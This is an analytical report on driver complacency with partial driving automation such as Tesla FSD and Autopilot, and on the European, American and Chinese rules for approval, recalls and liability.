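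Group C also did most of the Pilot Assist driving, so its result deserves the most weight. But its members drove more on motorways than the other groups and had software that kept steering in more places. Their training stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups' training stressed its limits. The study can't separate these causes. Group C may have become complacent within days, or its members may have been more inclined to multitask with any such system.

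Hands-off driving followed a different pattern, increasing mainly in group A. That group had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of its Pilot Assist time at first and 6.2% later. Group B almost never let go, and group C's share rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the increase among group A's ten drivers, so the two papers are not independent evidence of it. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, those drivers became more than 12 times as likely to let go as in manual driving.

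The Volvo study recorded drivers' activities but not where they looked. Reagan and colleagues cite other field studies in which people using partial automation spent more time looking down or around the cabin.

### Learning to satisfy the monitor

Another team from IIHS and MIT followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention only through a torque sensor in the steering.

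The drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half the cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. They usually responded within three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those continued until the car locked the driver out, including 12 for a single driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Video showed that, around the time of the warnings, drivers looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before. They also let go of the wheel again sooner after a warning ended. They had learned how long they could ignore the car and which responses would end a warning, so the fall in escalations did not show that they had become more attentive.

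With so few escalations, one or two drivers could account for much of the 64% fall. The study also covers a version of Autopilot that relied on the torque sensor alone. Tesla now uses the cabin camera as its main monitor, so nudging the wheel is less likely to prevent a warning. Even in newer systems, though, the number of warnings depends on what drivers have learned about the monitor as well as how attentive they are.

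Neither study tested a system that drives on city streets, and there is much less independent evidence about long-term use of such systems. Wang and Zhou's collection of real-road takeovers includes some urban driving, but it consists of 20-second recordings, and they did not study how individual drivers changed over months. They describe a larger MIT project that has followed 122 people over 511,000 miles in production cars with partial automation.

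### Warnings before 513 million lane changes

Tesla's data, which include city streets, suggest that drivers stay attentive. Between 6 October and 5 December 2025, FSD made about 513 million lane changes in North America. In 2.5% of them, the driver had received an attention warning in the previous seven seconds, and in 0.6% that warning was an eyes-on-road request. The rates were slightly higher on other roads than on motorways. Tesla concludes that distraction during lane changes is rare, and uses the result to support its request that FSD be allowed to start them regardless of the driver's detected state.

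The percentages are small partly because they cover only the seven seconds before each lane change. If those seconds were typical of the whole drive, 2.5% would mean a warning roughly every five minutes, and 0.6% an eyes-on-road request about every 20 minutes. The real intervals may differ, since drivers may look up when the indicator comes on. About 3.1 million lane changes in two months followed an eyes-on-road request.

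The larger problem is that the percentage comes from the monitor being assessed. If the monitor warns after five seconds, a driver who looks at a phone for four seconds before a lane change counts as attentive. So does a driver who looks down as the car starts to move over and gets a warning only afterwards. If Tesla made the monitor less strict, the percentage would fall without anyone paying more attention. Digital Trends mentions reports of owners fooling the camera with plastic doll heads, and a driver who succeeded at this would also count as attentive.

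The monitor can also warn drivers who are paying attention. Most of the warnings were hands-on requests, and some of the drivers who received them were probably ready to steer, as many were in the Autopilot study. Unless the monitor misses most long lapses in attention, the data make it unlikely that drivers ignore the road for long periods before most lane changes. But Tesla does not separate new owners from experienced ones, so the figures can't show whether attention declines over months.

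### Safety checks in European test cars

Tesla also examined where drivers looked in the five seconds before a wheel reached the lane line. It analyzed 28,307 lane changes in its European engineering cars, 16,013 of them with FSD and the rest manual. Tesla counted a safety check if the driver looked at least once at a side mirror, a side window, the rear-view mirror or the screen.

| Direction | With FSD | Manual |
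|---|---|---|
| Left | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Right | 91.8% | 81.4% |

Tesla takes this as strong evidence against complacency, but it trains these drivers to use FSD with as little input as possible, and supervising the car is their job. They also probably saw more failures than owners do. Tesla says that demonstration drives with people who weren't trained safety drivers gave consistent results, but those drives are poor evidence of how an owner supervises the car alone after six months.

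The definition of a check is also broad. A glance at the screen counts, whether the driver is studying the planned path or choosing music. At the start of the five seconds, 21% to 26% of drivers were already looking somewhere that counted as a check. As a rough illustration, suppose that a driver has a 24% chance of looking at one of these places at any moment, and that moments a second apart are independent. Over six moments, the chance of at least one "check" is 1 − 0.76⁶, or 81%, even if the driver is not preparing for a lane change. Real glances aren't independent, and some drivers may already have been preparing at the start, so the true background rate could be lower. Even so, the 92% figure is weaker evidence that drivers were preparing for a lane change than it first appears.

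The comparison with manual driving is more useful because the same definition applies to both. It suggests that trained drivers look around at least as much when supervising as when driving manually. However, checking the mirrors helps them notice a car in the next lane, not a solid line beside their own.

### Fewer signs of fatigue

In Tesla's study of fatigue on North American motorways in 2025, the driver monitoring system recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles with FSD (0.44 per 1,000 miles) and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving (1.34 per 1,000 miles). The rate with FSD was 67% lower.

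A real benefit is plausible, because steering for hours is tiring and a rested driver is better able to step in. But the study covers only about one in 765 of the motorway miles that Tesla reports for FSD that year, and an even smaller share of the manual miles. Tesla doesn't explain how it selected the miles in the study or control for time of day or trip length, so the manual miles may include more late-night driving.

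The measure may also work differently in the two conditions. Tesla says its drowsiness warning uses the cabin camera and responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include weaving, FSD would hide them by steering straight. Fatigue events also don't capture other kinds of poor supervision, such as a wide-awake driver reading messages.

### Training and practice

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely have to act. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Car owners can easily drive by hand now and then, which should help preserve their skill at changing lanes in traffic.

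Practice could also help owners notice violations. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task several hundred times, until it became automatic. Their performance then stayed steady throughout the session. Owners could practise on short videos of cars about to cross solid lines or drive straight from turn-only lanes. They would see frequent violations without anyone being put at risk. The laboratory signals were simple, though, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over to worn markings and local rules.

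Tesla's video and quiz are unlikely to have the same effect, because drivers complete them before first use and the problem develops later. The content of training may also matter. The Volvo drivers who heard most about the system's benefits were also the most distracted, although other differences between the groups could explain this.

### Periodic prompts

Regular prompts make drivers respond, but the response can become automatic. Bainbridge noted that operators required to write down instrument readings can do so without noticing the numbers. Autopilot drivers nudged the wheel in much the same way. Prompts also depend on what the monitor can detect. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that Ford's BlueCruise alerted immediately when something covered the driver's face or the camera, but did not detect when the driver's hands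 were occupied with another task.

A prompt is more useful when it directs attention to a particular decision, as a sound before a lane change does. Feedback could also help, since Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing improved their detection. At the end of each trip, a car could list the violations its driver had missed, but this would require a separate check against the traffic rules, because the driving policy does not detect its own errors.

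### Shared steering

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation systems. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on when the driver made a small steering correction, while GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped steering.

The owners watched videos of a car passing a pickup and trailer. When the trailer's tires touched the lane line, owners with shared steering were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the trailer had been weaving, they were 48% less likely. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people are reluctant to intervene if they then have to reactivate the system.

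These are stated intentions, and Nissan and Tesla buyers may differ in other ways. Most owners also believed that their system allowed shared steering, even when it didn't, so conscious knowledge of the design can't explain the difference. Shared steering is still promising for compliance with lane markings, because a driver who can nudge the car back from a line without turning off the automation has less reason to wait before intervening. A system that resists the nudge, or resumes the lane change afterwards, would lose that benefit.

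### Limits on where the system runs

A carmaker can also restrict its system to places where missed violations are rare or do little harm. Ford, for example, limits BlueCruise to highways. A system could hand control back before a busy exit so the driver doesn't have to catch a late lane change.

The car has to hand over control early enough for the driver to assess the traffic. If it does so beside the exit queue, the driver starts with the hardest part of the trip and has little time to look for a gap. At 100 km/h, a handover one kilometre before the queue gives the driver 36 seconds before reaching it.

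People driving manually break rules too. In the Texas study of toll and carpool lanes, about 9% of drivers changing lanes crossed the solid markings. Turning the software off near exits would therefore reduce violations only if drivers cross solid lines there less often than the supervised software does.

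## Approval, recalls and liability

Ford chose to limit BlueCruise to highways, but authorities can also impose such limits. European authorities examine a driving system before customers can use it, while American authorities mostly wait for evidence of a defect. China uses both approaches. In all three places the driver is responsible when the car breaks a traffic rule, though in 2025 an American jury found Tesla partly to blame for a fatal crash.

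### What Regulation 171 requires on traffic rules

The original text of the European rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), sets different standards depending on who starts a manoeuvre.

| Who starts the manoeuvre | The driver's part | Duty to follow traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Commands it | The system does not have to ensure that it is legal |
| The system, with confirmation | Approves the proposal | The system must not propose crossing a marking that drivers may not cross |
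| The system alone | Gets enough notice to react | The carmaker must design the system to follow national traffic rules |

The most specific rule on lane markings therefore covers a manoeuvre that a person must also approve. In the original text, the paragraph for detailed requirements on system-initiated manoeuvres contains only "Reserved". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a first series of amendments added provisions for these manoeuvres and for skipping requests to put hands on the wheel.

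The wording also affects how an authority checks compliance. A system must always meet a "shall" requirement, including in tests. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that are hard to test directly, so the authority examines the design instead. This works if the design contains a list of traffic rules, but inspecting a trained network reveals little about whether the car will stay behind a solid line.

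UNECE accepts in the introduction to its regulation that systems may not follow every traffic rule, because the rules vary so much between countries. The driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this", so the regulation relies on drivers to catch illegal manoeuvres. In the next paragraph, however, UNECE warns that drivers will trust a better system more and may supervise it less closely.

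A separate requirement, called controllability, obliges carmakers to allow for the driver's reaction time, so that the driver can intervene safely at any moment, including partway through a manoeuvre. It doesn't specify a number of seconds. A car that drifts over a line within a second, as in the earlier example, would seem to fail the requirement, but the authority has to decide how much time is enough.

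### Why Tesla asked for exemptions

Tesla argues that a learned network doesn't fit fixed rules. It also says the regulation prevents FSD from taking safe actions it has learned, and restricts comfort and convenience so much that fewer people would adopt a system that improves safety.

Current law is partly incompatible with end-to-end driving systems. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that some of the exemptions are needed because the law assumes separate systems working in parallel, whereas an end-to-end system works as one. But a ban on crossing certain lines applies to the car's path, regardless of how the software chose it.

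Traficom also notes that FSD can operate without identifying lane markings. This is useful when snow covers the road, but it also means the car can keep driving when it has no way to check whether a lane change is legal.

One of Tesla's five exemption requests concerns speed, as described earlier. The other four would let FSD:

- start manoeuvres itself and omit hands-on requests on motorways, if the camera can monitor the driver;
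- do the same on other roads;
- start manoeuvres regardless of the driver's detected state or any warning in progress;
- exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration.

The third request would remove the rule that, in the earlier example, kept the car in its lane while the driver looked at a phone. Tesla's main evidence is that, by its own figures, only 2.5% of FSD's lane changes closely followed an attention warning. But if that is right, the existing rule would delay or block few lane changes, so keeping it would cause little disruption. The best argument for an exemption is that abandoning a necessary lane change can also be dangerous, for instance where a lane ends. A narrower exemption could cover those cases.

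The fourth request concerns a limit of 3 m/s² on the sideways acceleration that a carmaker may specify for keeping a car in its lane. In a bend, this acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius. A car reaches the limit at about 44 km/h in a bend with a 50 m radius, and at 24 km/h in one with a 15 m radius, as on a small roundabout.

Tesla reports that FSD reaches accelerations of 3 m/s² or more 55% to 75% less often than people driving Teslas manually with active safety features. This supports the claim that FSD drives smoothly, but gives little evidence of whether drivers can correct it when it exceeds the limit. A car that starts accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² moves 0.8 m in about 0.7 seconds, so a wheel 0.8 m from a solid line would reach it before most drivers could respond.

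### The exemption route

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows an authority to approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The applicant must show that it is at least as safe, and protects the environment at least as well, as those rules require. Approval then follows these steps:

1. One country's authority grants a provisional approval, valid in that country.
2. Other member states may recognise it on their own territory.
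3. The European Commission proposes an EU-wide authorisation, and the member states vote on it in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles.
4. If they approve, the Commission must start adapting the rules to the new technology.

Traficom expects the last step to take around two years, after which every carmaker could use the technology. The safety group ETSC therefore argues in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that a vote on one company's product is really a decision about future regulation. It objects that the committee meets in private and gives outside groups no formal opportunity to ask questions. Tesla's need to protect commercial secrets doesn't fully answer this objection, because a regulator could publish the exemptions and the safety evidence without publishing the software.

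According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, Ford had already obtained approval for hands-free motorway driving under Article 39. Tesla's application is broader because it also covers city streets, where the car has many more traffic rules to follow.

### The Dutch approval

RDW approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that the approved software is version 2026.3.6 and that the process covered more than 400 compliance requirements. Drivers may let go of the wheel if they watch the road and keep their hands free, and repeated inattention temporarily locks them out.

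Besides using Tesla's data, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs, spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed the data. It compared test cars using FSD in Europe with recent Teslas without it. If trained safety drivers supervised those test cars, as they did in Tesla's engineering fleet, the comparison may overstate how safe the system is with ordinary owners.

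After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In June, it announced that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the rates in Tesla's own data for manual driving in Europe, that distance would produce about two to nine major collisions, depending on the type of road. Having no major collisions would be encouraging, but RDW does not define "relevant", and a traffic violation that caused no harm probably would not count.

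RDW first called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" and later "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test and easier to defend.

RDW also warns that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable, which weakens arguments both for and against adopting the system in Europe. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* asks why a country should adopt a system whose US version is under two federal investigations, but the American software's violations may not occur in the European version. Tesla's billions of American miles are likewise weak evidence that the European version is safe.

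### Countries for and against

By December 2026, eleven other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval: Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. Some did so despite reservations. TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an Estonian official who still had concerns about speeding but said Estonia had approved the system because the driver remains ultimately responsible.

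In June, Finland's Traficom raised doubts about driver supervision as well as speeding. It described the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's primary means of managing risk, but questioned whether drivers could perform that role. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first reach for it, possibly while it is turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip. If reaching the wheel adds half a second, a car drifting sideways at 0.8 m/s moves another 40 cm before the driver starts to correct it.

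The Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) unless Tesla removed the car's ability to exceed speed limits. *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), by the safety group ETSC, asked member states to reject both speed-related functions. Germany had reservations about the speed offset, use in cities and the driver's responsibility, according to Motori Magazine's *UE blocca l'autorizzazione al Full Self‑Driving di Tesla* (2026). The magazine also describes a Belgian test in which FSD ignored 30 km/h signs and often tried to overtake cyclists on cycle paths.

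Tesla then made concessions. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved a lower cap on the speed offset in November. According to Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, warnings about inattention come earlier, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The changes address speeding more directly than lane markings, which the public objections barely cover.

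EU approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates how much support the countries already using the system could provide.

| Countries voting in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 that allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| The same 12 and Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
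| The same 12, Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Required | 15 | 65% |

A country that recognises the Dutch approval does not have to vote for EU approval. Germany has said it supports EU approval, but France's position is unclear. Tesla Mag reports that the French government has not publicly stated a position, while TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that France won't authorise the system as it stands.

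The committee's agenda for 15 December 2026 lists the proposal "with possible vote", after meetings in June and October ended without one. Jakobi cites a Commission letter saying that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary. If the member states reject the proposal, the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it will end after six months.

Countries that recognise the Dutch approval also depend on RDW to interpret the monitoring data. ETSC reports that when a Swiss representative asked about incidents in those countries, RDW said it would contact their authorities and discuss the situation. ETSC wants independent investigators to examine crashes and publish their findings, as they do in aviation, because a software fault can affect every car running the same version.

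### From investigation to recall in the United States

Carmakers do not need approval to sell a Level 2 system in the United States. They certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. Those standards include no test of whether driving software obeys traffic lights or lane markings.

To force a change, NHTSA must show that a vehicle has a safety defect, meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death. The agency usually begins with complaints and crash reports. If they suggest a pattern, it may open a preliminary evaluation, such as PE25012. It may then move to an engineering analysis, in which it examines the fault more closely and may run its own tests.

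A carmaker can agree to a recall at any stage, and most recalls are voluntary in this sense. If the company refuses, NHTSA can make a formal finding, hear its objections and order a recall, which the company can challenge in court. Once a carmaker decides that a defect exists, it has five working days to report it. It must also notify owners and repair the fault free of charge.

The recall process suits dangerous violations better than minor ones. Running a red light plainly creates a risk of injury. Crossing a solid white line in a slow queue may be illegal without creating enough risk to count as a safety defect, so a car could do it regularly without being recalled.

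### The February 2023 recall

In January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned about how FSD Beta behaved at intersections and asked for a recall. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed in February to recall 362,758 vehicles. The faults included driving straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, entering on a steady yellow light without due caution and failing to stop fully at stop signs. The software could also fail to respond enough when the speed limit changed.

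Tesla said that it knew of no injuries or deaths linked to these faults. It corrected the faults with a software update sent over the internet, so owners didn't have to visit a workshop. Such updates are one of the main safety advantages of modern cars because a company can repair a whole fleet in weeks, although confirming that the repair worked is harder.

Engineers can't switch off a behaviour that a network has learned the way they could switch off the rolling-stop function. They can change the training data or the reward and then measure how often the behaviour recurs, but they can't rule out recurrence by inspecting the code.

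Suppose Tesla wanted to show that an updated policy drives straight on from a turn-only lane on fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches. To be 95% confident, it would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 1/10,000 falls below 5% only after about 30,000 approaches. As with the fixed-route tests in Europe, repeated drives through a few junctions would not be enough. Tesla would also need to review approaches on which the driver intervened, since the intervention may have prevented a violation.

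A successful test of one version is weak evidence about later versions. In August 2023, six months after the recall, Tesla demonstrated a version that relied far more on learned driving. Retraining changes weights that the network uses in many situations, so an update meant to improve one manoeuvre can affect another. By October 2025, NHTSA was again investigating reports of Teslas driving straight on from turn-only lanes. These reports show why regulators can't treat one update as a permanent remedy, though they don't prove that the 2023 repair failed, because both the software and the number of cars had changed.

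NHTSA could instead require Tesla to test every new version on a fixed set of junctions, and on new junctions so that engineers can't train only for the test. Europe's system is closer to this. TechCentral.ie reports that an authority tests every update before release and can refuse it. This also delays improvements for European drivers.

### China's rules

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened the rules with a notice telling carmakers to test driver-assistance updates properly and file them with the authorities before release. They also barred companies from using updates to hide defects and called for driver monitoring in cars with combined driver assistance, the official term for systems that control both steering and speed.

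On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway, killing three people. Its driver-assistance system had been steering shortly before the crash. At a meeting on 16 April, the ministry told carmakers not to advertise these systems with terms such as "autonomous driving", not to test unfinished software on customers, and to update software less often. Less frequent updates could delay repairs as well as the introduction of new faults, though carmakers could still issue urgent safety updates.

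The ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance in September 2025 and plans for it to take effect on 1 January 2027. The draft covers systems that stay in one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route. It requires systems to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and to be tested on tracks and public roads. As in Europe, a mandatory standard would let authorities keep a system off the market without first showing that it had caused crashes.

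### Who pays for a violation

If a Level 2 car runs a red light or crosses a solid line, the driver gets the ticket. A spokesperson for Denmark's road authority told Reuters that drivers have full responsibility when using FSD, including for speed limits. Holding drivers responsible gives them a reason to pay attention and spares police from having to determine which system was on. But the carmaker has little reason to correct minor violations, because drivers pay the fines and the company may never hear about them.

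A civil court can divide responsibility differently after a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light, went off the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

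McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored them poorly and exaggerated what the system could do. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to challenge it in the federal appeals court.

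The verdict shows that a driver's admitted negligence does not automatically clear the carmaker. A traffic ticket usually depends only on whether the driver broke a rule, while a product-liability case can also depend on whether the design made the mistake more likely. The verdict does not make Tesla responsible for every violation, however, because it does not bind other juries and concerned an older Autopilot system that was not designed to stop at that junction.

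### The name on the product

Drivers' understanding of their duty to supervise depends partly on what the carmaker calls the system. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department did not suspend either licence immediately and gave Tesla time to change its marketing. In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had avoided a suspension because it had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California.

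Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its more advanced system. It dropped "Full Self-Driving" from the name in Europe after pressure from Germany's transport ministry. The introduction to Regulation 171 supports such pressure, since it advises carmakers not to use terms that national authorities consider misleading.

The California decision concerned advertising, not how well the software drives. A more accurate name should reduce misunderstanding among new users, but it probably helps less with owners who have watched the system drive well for months.

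### A duty the driver can perform

Tesla argues that judging FSD only by how it performs manoeuvres misrepresents its safety design, which also includes driver monitoring, education, warnings and a driver who can take over. Owners agree to supervise the system before they can use it, and can switch it off at any time. On this view, a driver who ignores the road has broken the agreement, and holding Tesla responsible would reward carelessness.

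This argument is strong when the driver had time to act. A driver who looks at a phone while the car approaches a visible red light has neglected a duty they could have performed. The Miami jury assigned most of the responsibility to McGee, which is consistent with this argument.

The case for holding the driver liable is much weaker when the car leaves too little time to respond. If a wheel will cross a line in one second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond can't stop it, even if they agreed to supervise. Fining the driver can't prevent the next such violation, because they had no opportunity to behave differently. The carmaker can prevent it by designing the car to give earlier notice, move more gradually or not attempt the manoeuvre.

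ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europes towards a road safety cliff edge* objects more broadly that people get worse at supervising a system as it appears more capable. This doesn't excuse every inattentive driver, since many people supervise well and drivers can choose to put down their phones. But a carmaker that knows attention will decline can't reasonably base its safety case on drivers staying as alert as trained testers.

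Courts and regulators could use the time budget to separate these cases. The driver should bear most of the responsibility if the car's log shows that an attentive driver had several seconds to prevent the violation, and the carmaker should if the log shows less time than people need to respond. For this to work after an ordinary ticket, drivers would need access to the log, and it would have to record when the car first showed what it was about to do.
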